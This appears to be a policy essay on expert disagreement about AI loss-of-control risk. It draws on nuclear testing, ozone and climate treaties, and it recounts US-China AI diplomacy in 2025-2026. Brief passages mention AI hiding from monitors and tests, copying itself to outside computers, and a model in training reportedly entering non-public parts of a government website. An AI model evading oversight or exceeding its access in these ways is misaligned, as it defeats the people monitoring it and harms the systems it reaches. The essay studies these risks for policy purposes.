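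Reporting the spread of opinion with the numbers gives this official the least room to misstate what experts think. The official can't claim that most experts dismiss the danger, and anyone can work out that the median is 5% and the average about 7.5%. With the payoffs in the illustrative model, both figures fall in the range where a state should hold back if it expects its rival to. Without the numbers, "some experts think it implausible and others think it likely" could describe 39 doubters and one worried member. The Scholars Strategy Network recommends measuring scientists' opinions repeatedly in a standard way, to show whether a minority is growing or shrinking. If the ten doubters fell to four in two years, both governments would see the change. The network also suggests gauging opinion from published papers and statements, but expects that to work best in mature fields, and the study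 of AI's dangers isn't one.

A probability range is shorter, but it doesn't show that half the panel said 5%. It also looks like a margin of error around one estimate, although the members hold rival theories. An official who reads it that way may settle on about 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, and feel justified in racing. Even if a range causes less alarm than open disagreement, a panel shouldn't use one to hide disagreement.

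An official who endorses the if-then statement accepts now that something would be dangerous if it happened later. Two governments could endorse it without agreeing on how likely the danger is, and each would know what the other had endorsed. But it gives them an excuse to wait, and the developer whose AI first met the condition would have a strong reason not to report it. With this wording, AI that can hide from its monitors might also hide from the test, so the panel would do better to choose a condition that AI would meet earlier, such as copying itself to an outside computer during a test.

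A statement that AI systems are not guaranteed to be safe is the easiest for everyone to sign, but it changes the fewest minds, except where a government already requires developers to prove their systems safe.

A minority note shows who disagrees and why. If the ten doubters came from both the United States and China, each government could see that the dispute didn't follow national lines. If all ten were American, Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether the US government shared their fears. A prominent note could also make the doubters seem more numerous than they are. Koehler's participants misjudged the balance of opinion after reading one comment from each side, and a page of doubters' reasons beside one sentence from the majority could have a larger effect. The majority should therefore explain its reasons at least as fully.

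A panel can combine these formats. In the invented case, the most useful pair would be the spread of opinion and the if-then statement, because together they show where the doubters differ from the members in the middle. Both groups expect a 10% chance of ruin if AI gains the dangerous abilities, but the doubters put the chance of its gaining them at 1%, while the members in the middle put it at 50%. An official who still wanted to side with the doubters would have to defend the 1% estimate, and could do so only until AI started to show those abilities in tests.

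## Agreements reached, and not reached, while scientists disagreed

Governments, some of them bitter rivals, restricted nuclear testing in 1963 and ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, while scientists were still arguing about how much harm each did. Scientists have agreed about the cause of climate change for decades, yet governments have restrained themselves much less on it.

Political scientists have a theory about when experts change what governments do. Haas (1992) uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Leaders who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their own interests are, so they ask these experts. If members of one community advise several governments, those governments may come to see their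 interests in the same way and coordinate their policies. The experts' influence lasts longer if they gain posts in ministries and international secretariats.

According to Haas, leaders want these experts to explain how a process works and what is likely to follow from an action, not to guess at other states' intentions or the probability of a discrete event. An estimate of the chance of losing control of AI is such a guess, whereas the finding that no known method assures control is closer to the explanation leaders want.

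### A panel that hid its differences

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its fallout, or radioactive dust, contaminated hundreds of people, including the crew of a Japanese tuna boat. Higuchi's *Political Fallout* describes how American and Soviet geneticists used the uproar to publicise the hereditary damage that radiation causes, but failed to reach a consensus. The American and British governments wanted to keep the subject separate from the question of banning tests, so they backed a purely technical United Nations committee and commissioned studies from distinguished scientists at home.

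In the United States, the National Academy of Sciences gave the genetic question to a panel of 16 scientists, who reported in June 1956. They agreed that even the smallest dose of radiation causes some harmful mutations, and that the harm grows in proportion to the total dose. They were much less sure of the amounts, and put the dose that would double the natural mutation rate somewhere between 5 and 150 roentgens, the unit then in use. They estimated that fallout would give the average American about 0.1 roentgens over 30 years if testing continued at its recent pace, though the true figure might be five times higher or lower. Together, those ranges meant that fallout might raise the mutation rate by as little as 0.01% or as much as 10%.

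The panel admitted a great deal of uncertainty but hid how far its members disagreed with one another. According to Calabrese's *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling*, members had separately estimated how many children in later generations radiation would harm, and withheld the results because they were "wildly divergent". Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines how worries about credibility and authority affected the panel's choice between reaching a consensus and reporting its disagreements accurately. Dellsén's *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, summarizing Beatty's research, notes that the members also disagreed about how to do the calculation.

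Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes Beatty on why experts are tempted to hide their disagreements. If they argue in public, people may wonder whether they are experts at all, especially if they have no record of past success. Researchers who forecast the behaviour of superintelligence are in that position.

Calabrese goes further and accuses the panel of falsifying the scientific record. That charge deserves more caution, because Calabrese has long criticised the rule that harm is proportional to dose and discloses funding from the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation for other research, though not for this paper. But Beatty's work independently supports the basic claim that the panel concealed disagreement.

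The panel's members agreed publicly, but the controversy continued because a British committee reported in the same month and differed on one of the main risks. Higuchi writes that the two committees were similarly reassuring about genetic damage but strongly disagreed about the cancer risk from strontium-90, a radioactive element in fallout that collects in bone. Campaigners on both sides of the Atlantic responded by demanding that governments suspend tests as a precaution.

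Open disagreement therefore helped the case for restraint, contrary to what most of the experiments on public opinion would suggest. The likely reason is that disagreement weakens whichever claim people were relying on, and in 1956 that was both governments' claim that tests were safe. News that experts disagree about AI could alarm officials today if they start by assuming that developers can control it, but reassure them if they start from a warning.

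### What Soviet and American scientists both accepted

The United Nations committee had members from 15 countries, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. In June 1958 they unanimously adopted a report, published in August. The N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* quotes its main conclusion, that all steps to reduce people's exposure to radiation "will act to the benefit of human health". The members listed ending contamination from nuclear explosions as one such step, but added that decisions about taking those steps were outside the scope of their work.

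The committee's members recorded their differences in footnotes, with the votes. The Soviet member wanted the committee to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests, but the proposal lost by ten votes to three, with two abstentions. India's member wanted a statement that tests were the main source of the current rise in contamination, and the committee split five to five, with five abstentions. The first vote seems to have split along Cold War lines, but in the second the United States voted for the Indian text, Britain voted against it and the Soviet Union abstained.

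Rolf Sievert, the Swedish member, said these disagreements were mostly not scientific. In a UN debate that December, recorded in United Nations' *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958), he said the committee was unanimous on the science, and that the dispute over the main conclusion concerned what its terms of reference allowed it to say. Washington and Moscow could thus each see that the other's scientists had accepted the same biology, and exactly where they had disagreed over policy.

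Despite the agreement on biology, the two governments read the report in opposite ways. In the same debate, the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, said that the findings pointed to 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation if testing continued. The American delegate stressed that the estimates were tentative and had wide margins of uncertainty. Sievert's remarks to the meeting could have supported either man. He said that new research cast doubt on whether very small doses did proportional harm, in which case long-term exposure to some kinds of fallout might prove negligible. He also reported that radioactivity in the upper air over Sweden had reached five times its previous maximum.

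American diplomats had already concluded that uncertainty wouldn't protect them. Months before the debate, Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Washington in a secret telegram (U.S. State Department, *Telegram 1310 From USUN*). On the report's most pessimistic assumptions, the draft figures implied that continued testing could cause between 2,000 and 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year, and between 1,000 and 120,000 major genetic defects. The highest figure for genetic defects was 120 times the lowest, a gap nearly as large as the one between the sceptics and the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study of AI.

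Lodge expected the report to increase pressure for a halt, even though its figures showed that tests did much less harm than medical X-rays and natural radiation. He thought that if Washington replied that the estimates were highly uncertain, people would answer that "any error must be on safe side". He advised that if the government was moving towards suspending tests, it should say so before the report came out.

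Lodge's reasoning may not carry over to AI, because scientists could measure fallout in milk and rice, and nobody on the committee denied that it existed. The members were arguing about how many people it would harm.

### The dispute about detection

A test ban also needed a way to detect cheating. Experts from East and West met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to study the problem. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, describes one combined Western delegation facing four from the Soviet bloc. The experts agreed that a workable control system was technically feasible. Diplomats began negotiating a ban on 31 October, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing for nearly three years.

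The main difficulty was identifying underground tests. A bomb exploded in the air releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, but a buried bomb may leave only a tremor, which can look like an earthquake. According to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, the network that the United States already had around the Soviet Union in 1958 could detect and identify tests of at least 10 kilotons in the air or near the surface with 90–100% reliability. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) Reliability fell to 30% for tests of 3 kilotons. The network could also detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons but couldn't identify them.

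Detection didn't have to be perfect. In 1958 an American working group, whose conclusions the U.S. State Department has published, thought that with a suitable network in place, the Soviet Union could not improve its weapons much by secret testing without a great risk of discovery. The group made an exception for small weapons, and the dispute was about how large that exception was.

For underground tests, the Geneva experts had relied on seismic records from a single American explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test. The United States carried out several more tests in October 1958. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts, then told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the old, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. They also indicated that the proposed system could identify underground explosions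 only above about 20 kilotons, instead of the 5 the experts had hoped for. RAND researchers then worked out that a country could muffle a secret test by exploding the bomb in a very large cavern. When Soviet and Western experts met again late in 1959, they couldn't agree on what the new data meant.

This disagreement was narrower than the one about fallout but did more damage. It divided the scientists by country, so each government could suspect the other's experts of working for their own side's negotiators. It also concerned what the rival might do. An American who was wrong about seismology, unlike one who was wrong about the health risk from strontium-90, might let the Soviet Union build better weapons in secret.

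Brown and Bethe pointed out that underground testing, which engineers had devised to get rid of fallout, might also be the best way to hide a test. To prove that somebody had cheated, inspectors would have to find the radioactive remains underground and take a sample, which meant letting foreigners drill on Soviet territory. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering no more than three.

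The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Higuchi attributes it partly to a growing belief that contaminating bystanders was wrong, and partly to underground testing, which American opponents of arms control had developed to contain fallout without stopping tests altogether. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet leaders into wanting an agreement. The treaty required them to give up little, and the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded more bombs after it than before.

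Better seismology might not have been enough to produce a complete ban. Detection was far better in the 1990s than in 1963, but governments didn't agree on a ban until 1996, and the American Senate rejected it in 1999. Many people wanted to keep testing for other reasons, and they could cite doubts about verification as a respectable argument.

### Ozone and the expectation of substitutes

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

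The chemistry was plausible, but estimates of the damage kept changing. Between 1979 and 1984, the expected loss of ozone in successive reports from the National Academy of Sciences fell from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. In March 1985, when the official estimate of the danger was at its lowest, governments signed the Vienna Convention. They promised to cooperate on research and take appropriate measures, but did not limit any chemical.

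Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic base had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this ozone hole. Some researchers blamed chlorine, while others suspected changes in air currents or the solar cycle. Scientists flew instruments through the hole in August and September 1987 to find the cause. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, before the results were public, and agreed to halve industrial countries' consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

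Governments didn't wait for scientists to agree because the costs of the Montreal Protocol were low and the potential harm was large. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country acted, cutting CFCs would still have brought Americans more than $1.3 trillion. In terms of the illustrative model of an AI race, holding back was better for the United States whatever other countries did, so it didn't need to know what Soviet leaders believed.

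DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Many weren't yet on sale when governments signed the treaty, so negotiators were acting on an expectation of cheap substitutes. Replacement sometimes proved easier than expected. Electronics companies, for example, found that they could clean many circuit boards with water, or skip the cleaning. The treaty arguably also produced the substitutes, because companies had little reason to invest in them until they expected limits. Both accounts are probably partly true, but the treaty could have this effect only because chemists had a good idea of what to look for.

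Governments could also enforce the protocol. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and members banned trade in them with non-members. Anyone with the right instruments can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. After the Chinese authorities cracked down, emissions fell.

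Governments also made concessions to get reluctant countries to join. The Soviet Union obtained an exception for factories it was already building. China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch to other chemicals.

Scientific agreement did affect what happened next. By March 1988 an international panel had confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole, and DuPont announced that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. The agreement they had made while the evidence was incomplete was modest, but it included a procedure for tightening the limits, which they used when the evidence arrived.

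### Strong agreement about climate, and weak restraint

In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2007 it was more than 90% sure that people had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. The largest remaining dispute was over how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. For more than three decades, most assessments put this between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, a threefold range, compared with a 120-fold range for the genetic harm from fallout.

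Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut emissions by about 5% on average. Before negotiations ended, the American Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew from it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, which the United States has left twice, each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

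Cheating wasn't the main obstacle, since governments can estimate one another's use of coal, oil and gas fairly well. Cost was. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated around 2000 that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and spare it only about $12 billion of damage. Later research has raised estimates of climate damage considerably, so the comparison is out of date, but it shows the sums that American politicians had in front of them. For CFCs, the benefits had been more than 150 times the costs, and for Kyoto they were less than a twentieth. (Barrett and Dannenberg's games suggest a further difficulty, that nobody knows exactly where climate change becomes catastrophic.)

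Governments have made more progress where substitutes became cheap. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, and countries that had shown little interest in treaties installed huge numbers of panels. Scientists' warnings helped bring this about, because governments that believed them had subsidised solar power while it was still expensive.

### Whether epistemic communities explain the outcomes

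Haas chose ozone as one of the theory's leading cases, and it fits fairly well. Atmospheric scientists and officials at environmental agencies shared a theory of the cause and wanted controls on CFCs. But the prospect of substitutes, and estimates that the benefits of controls would far exceed the costs, also explain much of the agreement, so it is hard to tell how much the experts added.

The idea of an epistemic community fits the fallout scientists poorly. They agreed that radiation causes mutations, but they had no common way of calculating the harm, and the United Nations committee's vote on ending tests shows that they had no common policy project either. States agreed to the treaty anyway. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, identifies a different group as an epistemic community, the American experts who developed the theory of nuclear arms control. Their ideas helped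 to create an international understanding of how rivals could limit weapons. No one had fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations of one depended on abstract models, much as expectations of losing control of AI do now. The experts were all American at first, and a way of managing the rivalry between states spread from them to other countries.

Climate change is the hardest case for the theory. Climate scientists have shared causes and standards of evidence for decades, they advise nearly every government, and many openly want emissions cut. Haas can answer that the theory allows for international power and domestic politics to limit what experts achieve. A study of postwar economic policy in the same journal issue found that experts' agreement prevailed only in areas away from the "political whirl". This answer is plausible, but if experts prevail only where politics lets them, then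 politics explains most of the outcome.

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) reports that most research on epistemic communities has examined single cases and concentrated on groups of scientists. This makes it hard to tell how often such communities form and fail. Researchers are also more likely to notice a group of experts who helped write a treaty than one that ministers ignored.

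### What three cases can prove

Nuclear testing gives two outcomes, because governments banned one kind of test in 1963 and allowed the other.

| Activity | Main scientific dispute | Cost of restraint | Could rivals detect cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | How many people fallout would harm | Low, once tests could move underground | Usually | Ban in 1963 |
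| Underground nuclear tests | Which explosions a network could identify | High for weapons programmes | Often not | Left out of the 1963 ban |
| Making CFCs | How much ozone would disappear, and what caused the hole | Low, and falling | Yes | Cut in 1987, then phase-out |
| Burning fossil fuels | How much the world would warm | High | Mostly | Weak, voluntary limits |

Scientific agreement about the size of a danger was neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to act. They adopted the atmospheric test ban and the Montreal Protocol without such agreement, and have done little about climate change despite having it.

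Scientific consensus may still matter, since governments strengthened the ozone treaty soon after the science was settled. The cases also don't show that states will act when scientists dispute whether a danger exists at all. Before either agreement, experts broadly accepted that radiation damages genes and that chlorine destroys ozone. Some prominent AI researchers deny that any comparable mechanism would lead AI to escape control. The AI dispute is therefore deeper than those over fallout and ozone, even where the numbers look similar.

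In all four rows, governments accepted restrictions where they had little to lose, and the breadth of the scientific dispute wasn't related to the outcome. But four cases are too few to show that small losses were the reason. The two activities that governments restricted were also the easiest to monitor, and anyone who picks famous cases already knows how they ended. The potential losses are also hard to judge, because people who wanted to keep testing had reasons to exaggerate them. In April 1958, President Eisenhower's science advisers thought that a complete halt after that year's tests would benefit the United States by preserving its technical lead for several years.

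Advanced AI resembles underground testing more than CFCs because it has great military value and rivals can't measure it in the air. To restrain AI without giving up much, governments would need a substitute, perhaps less autonomous AI that provides most of the benefits while people stay in charge. The test-ban treaty gives reason both to seek substitutes and to be wary of them. It removed most of the fallout, the danger the public could see, but let the arms race continue underground.

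## What Washington and Beijing have said and done, 2025 to 2026

Neither the United States nor China seems to have held back its own most capable AI for fear of losing control of it. Yet AI came up at all three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping from May to November 2026, and they agreed that each government should be able to warn the other about a serious incident.

The two governments started from different public positions. At an international summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States did not sign the summit's closing declaration, which China signed. That September, a Chinese standards committee listed loss of control among the dangers in a new version of its AI safety framework.

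In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's authority. The panel published nothing until July, so the United States can't have been voting against its finding that reliable methods of control are missing. But Washington had rejected in advance one of the few documents that might have helped to create common belief in the danger.

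### The May summit and the summer after it

Trump made a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes the distrust surrounding it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Two days before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of acting as an illegal agent of China.

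Trump and Xi discussed AI only lightly, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Neither government's account of the meeting mentioned their competition over technology, but China did announce that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026) took this as a sign that AI was moving into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less sure how much the new channels would achieve.

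On 24 July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was ready to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). By mid-September the governments had still held no formal talks about it, according to Olcott, Leahy and colleagues (2026) in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, a Financial Times report that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. When officials discussed AI in July, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in Chengdu, the subject was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An American Commerce Department official complained to China's internet regulator that Chinese companies were distilling American models, and the Chinese side called the charge baseless.

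### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading American laboratories to slow AI development for the sake of safety. Sam Altman also slowed development at OpenAI that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

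Amodei didn't want China to catch up in the meantime, so he asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to the best chips and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. He also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Chinese readers took this to mean that their country should help manage the danger while agreeing to stay behind.

The Chinese foreign ministry answered on the Monday that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, also quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

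Global Times used "fearmongering" to attack Amodei's claim that Chinese progress in AI was a grave danger to America and the world. The word therefore referred at least partly to fear of China, and was not necessarily a denial that AI is dangerous. According to Olcott and colleagues, the newspaper quoted an unnamed expert who called AI safety a global challenge that the major powers should tackle together, and who thought Amodei's motives were mainly commercial. China's security ministry had also published a warning about AI the day before.

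Trump rejected the slowdown for a different reason. He had repeatedly claimed that regulation could let China overtake America. After the May summit, he said that he and Xi had discussed guardrails for AI, but on the weekend of Amodei's essay he said there was no need for them. The following Monday he wrote, "We are leading China, and all others." He also told reporters in Ireland that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

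### The September summit in Washington

Xi came to the White House on 24 September. In his opening remarks he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control". Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, and that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the line the weekend before, during talks with He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic affairs. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that the talks also covered trade.

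Late on 25 September, the White House listed the results. The United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and would set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

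The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers. The administration uses the term largely as a new label for AI, so its officials don't necessarily mean superintelligence in the usual sense. When asked about the name the next day, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording and that the two sides should talk more and seek consensus (Zhao 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). The ministry did not say that China had adopted the name.

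### Whether the November round took place

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A week later, on the eve of the summit, the governments had still not announced a date for a separate session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

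There seems to be no public record of a separate session in November. But Trump and Xi discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments may have counted that as the planned exchange. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology, but accepted that it had harmful elements that needed careful management.

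Bessent reported the clearest result on 20 November, when he said the leaders had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The agreement he described goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. The two governments also described most of their other AI agreements differently.

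| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders chose "super intelligence" | China respects the American term but calls the forum an "AI Dialogue" |
| Work of the dialogue | Risks and benefits, including tests before release and human authority over important decisions | Risks and benefits, with no specific work listed |
| Human control | People must take part in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |
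| Result at Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", not defined | A call for more coordination on AI safety, with no mechanism named |

The difference over human control matters most for shared-fate deterrence. Requiring an officer to approve every missile launch would not stop an AI from copying itself out of a laboratory. Xi's phrase is broad enough to include that danger but Bessent's is not, so the leaders may have agreed on words with different dangers in mind.

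The incident channel could do more to create a shared belief in the danger, because a government that reports its own accident gives its rival better evidence of the danger than a speech would. It could also keep a government from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in training got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. If the website had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether this was an accident or an American attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still have no shared idea of which incidents deserve a warning or how to respond to one. A government might also keep quiet about an accident that revealed how far its AI had advanced.

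### Signs of belief inside each system

Chinese institutions differ in how seriously they seem to take the danger. On 13 September the Ministry of State Security issued what Olcott and colleagues call one of the most comprehensive warnings about AI so far from a senior Chinese authority. They report that it warned of dangers including cyberattacks, stolen data, political instability and military conflict. These are mostly things that people might do with AI or that it might lead to, and an official could fear all of them without expecting AI to escape human control.

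In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published a stronger statement. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Its publication is good evidence that the Party permits its members to discuss these dangers, and perhaps wants them to think about them, but weaker evidence that Xi would give up anything because of them.

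The people who build and regulate AI in China gave Olcott and colleagues a very different impression. Executives and investors at leading companies said there was no serious discussion of catastrophic or existential risk there. An investor in two model developers said AI safety was hardly ever mentioned at investors' meetings. An executive said companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot hoped to build AI as capable as humans, but generally assumed that Americans would do it first and that whoever did it first would have to answer the ethical questions.

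That assumption is a problem for shared-fate deterrence, because a Chinese developer who expects to come second can believe in the danger and still see it as an American responsibility. The assumption would also become harder to rely on if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't.

In Washington, the Treasury has shown the clearest interest, and newspapers had reported by April that Bessent was monitoring AI risks. In his November speech, he described the new dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and said the need to manage them would grow as the technology advanced. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. His job gives him other reasons to worry about AI, since he would have to deal with a cyberattack on banks whether a criminal or a runaway system carried it out.

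Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Trump also signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluation of the most advanced models and early government access to them. A government certain that AI was harmless would have little reason to test it for danger, but it might still want early access to a powerful tool.

Private researchers have talked about loss of control more directly than officials have. Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, the three Americans who travelled to China before the May summit, spoke at forums in Shanghai and Beijing and met privately with researchers, officials and company staff. Kelly presented a method borrowed from intelligence work for spotting the warning signs of loss of control before it becomes a crisis. In their account for the Institute for Security and Technology, the three concluded that there is a basis for structured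 dialogue. They had no authority to promise anything, but their hosts could expect their impressions to reach people in Washington, because Kelly had twice served on the National Security Council staff and Beall had worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon.

Before the September summit, Chinese think tanks and technology companies held further unofficial talks with Americans. Participants told Olcott and colleagues that both sides feared very powerful systems escaping control, and that the race between their countries made it harder to agree on guardrails. Some employees of leading AI companies took part, but the companies held no formal talks. Like the scientists' signed statements, the participants' agreement shows that the fear exists in both countries, but not how far it has spread in either government.

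### Whose advice the leaders took

The scientists who write the joint reports rarely appear in this record. Trump consulted Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ABC News, and Huang attended the summits in Beijing and Washington. Nvidia earns more when companies build AI faster, so Huang had a commercial interest in the advice he gave. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg joined Huang at the state dinner in September, so Trump could also hear from Altman, who had just slowed his own company down.

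Xi's advisers on AI are less visible. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, was among those who spoke publicly for cooperation. He told a defence conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for it. It is not publicly known whether Xi listens to them.

Both leaders left much of the negotiating to economic officials. Bessent and He were also bargaining over tariffs, and the November summit covered soybeans and oil shipments as well as AI. That arrangement got AI onto the agenda because the two men already had a reason to keep meeting. It may also encourage each side to see restraint as a concession that requires something in return, rather than something it would want for its own safety.

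### Why neither government has held back

Officials have seldom said in public that the science is unsettled, quoted the doubters, or asked for more research before acting. They would probably do so more often if disagreement among experts were the main obstacle. The closest example is probably from August 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a sudden leap to superintelligence had proved wrong. No official on either side seems to have cited the split described in the joint reports to justify racing. In ABC News' account of the September summit, outside analysts, rather than officials, disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

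This silence is only moderate evidence against the explanation, because an official who thinks the danger is remote may not bother to argue about it. The slogan "Whoever wins with AI wins" also leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control, so it makes sense only if that possibility is small. Trump may never have read a joint report, but the slogan would be much harder to repeat if nearly every expert expected disaster.

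Distrust fits what officials said far better, because each government accused the other of cheating and of using safety as a cover. In September the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Olcott and colleagues that the distillation charges created political pressure against cooperation.

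But a government that wanted restraint and only doubted its rival would probably also ask for proof, as the United States did when it demanded inspections of Soviet territory in the test-ban talks. Neither Trump nor Xi seems to have publicly asked for a way to verify limits on AI development, so distrust alone is a poor explanation. It may still explain why officials don't make proposals that they expect the other side to refuse.

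Trump has openly stated his wish to win, so this motive takes the least guesswork to establish. The menu on the page carrying the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release about an interview Trump gave in Shenzhen, lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities, ahead of the economy and national security. Bessent said after the summit that keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In line with this aim, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump met Xi, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

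Chinese leaders talk less about winning, and Xi's public remarks on AI are mostly about cooperation. Yet a person familiar with the thinking of Chinese regulators told Olcott and colleagues that strict oversight would not serve the national interest now, because China was still catching up. American officials say that they would lose their lead if they held back. Either country can therefore find a reason to race, whether it is ahead or behind.

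The two governments may also be worried about different things. Their officials have roughly agreed that AI is dangerous but named different dangers, as this would predict. Several experts told Olcott and colleagues that American debate centres on future existential risks, while Chinese regulators concentrate on present ones, such as cyberattacks and politically sensitive content. The governments themselves don't fit this contrast neatly. Trump dismissed fears of existential risk throughout September, and the Chinese Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published such fears in November.

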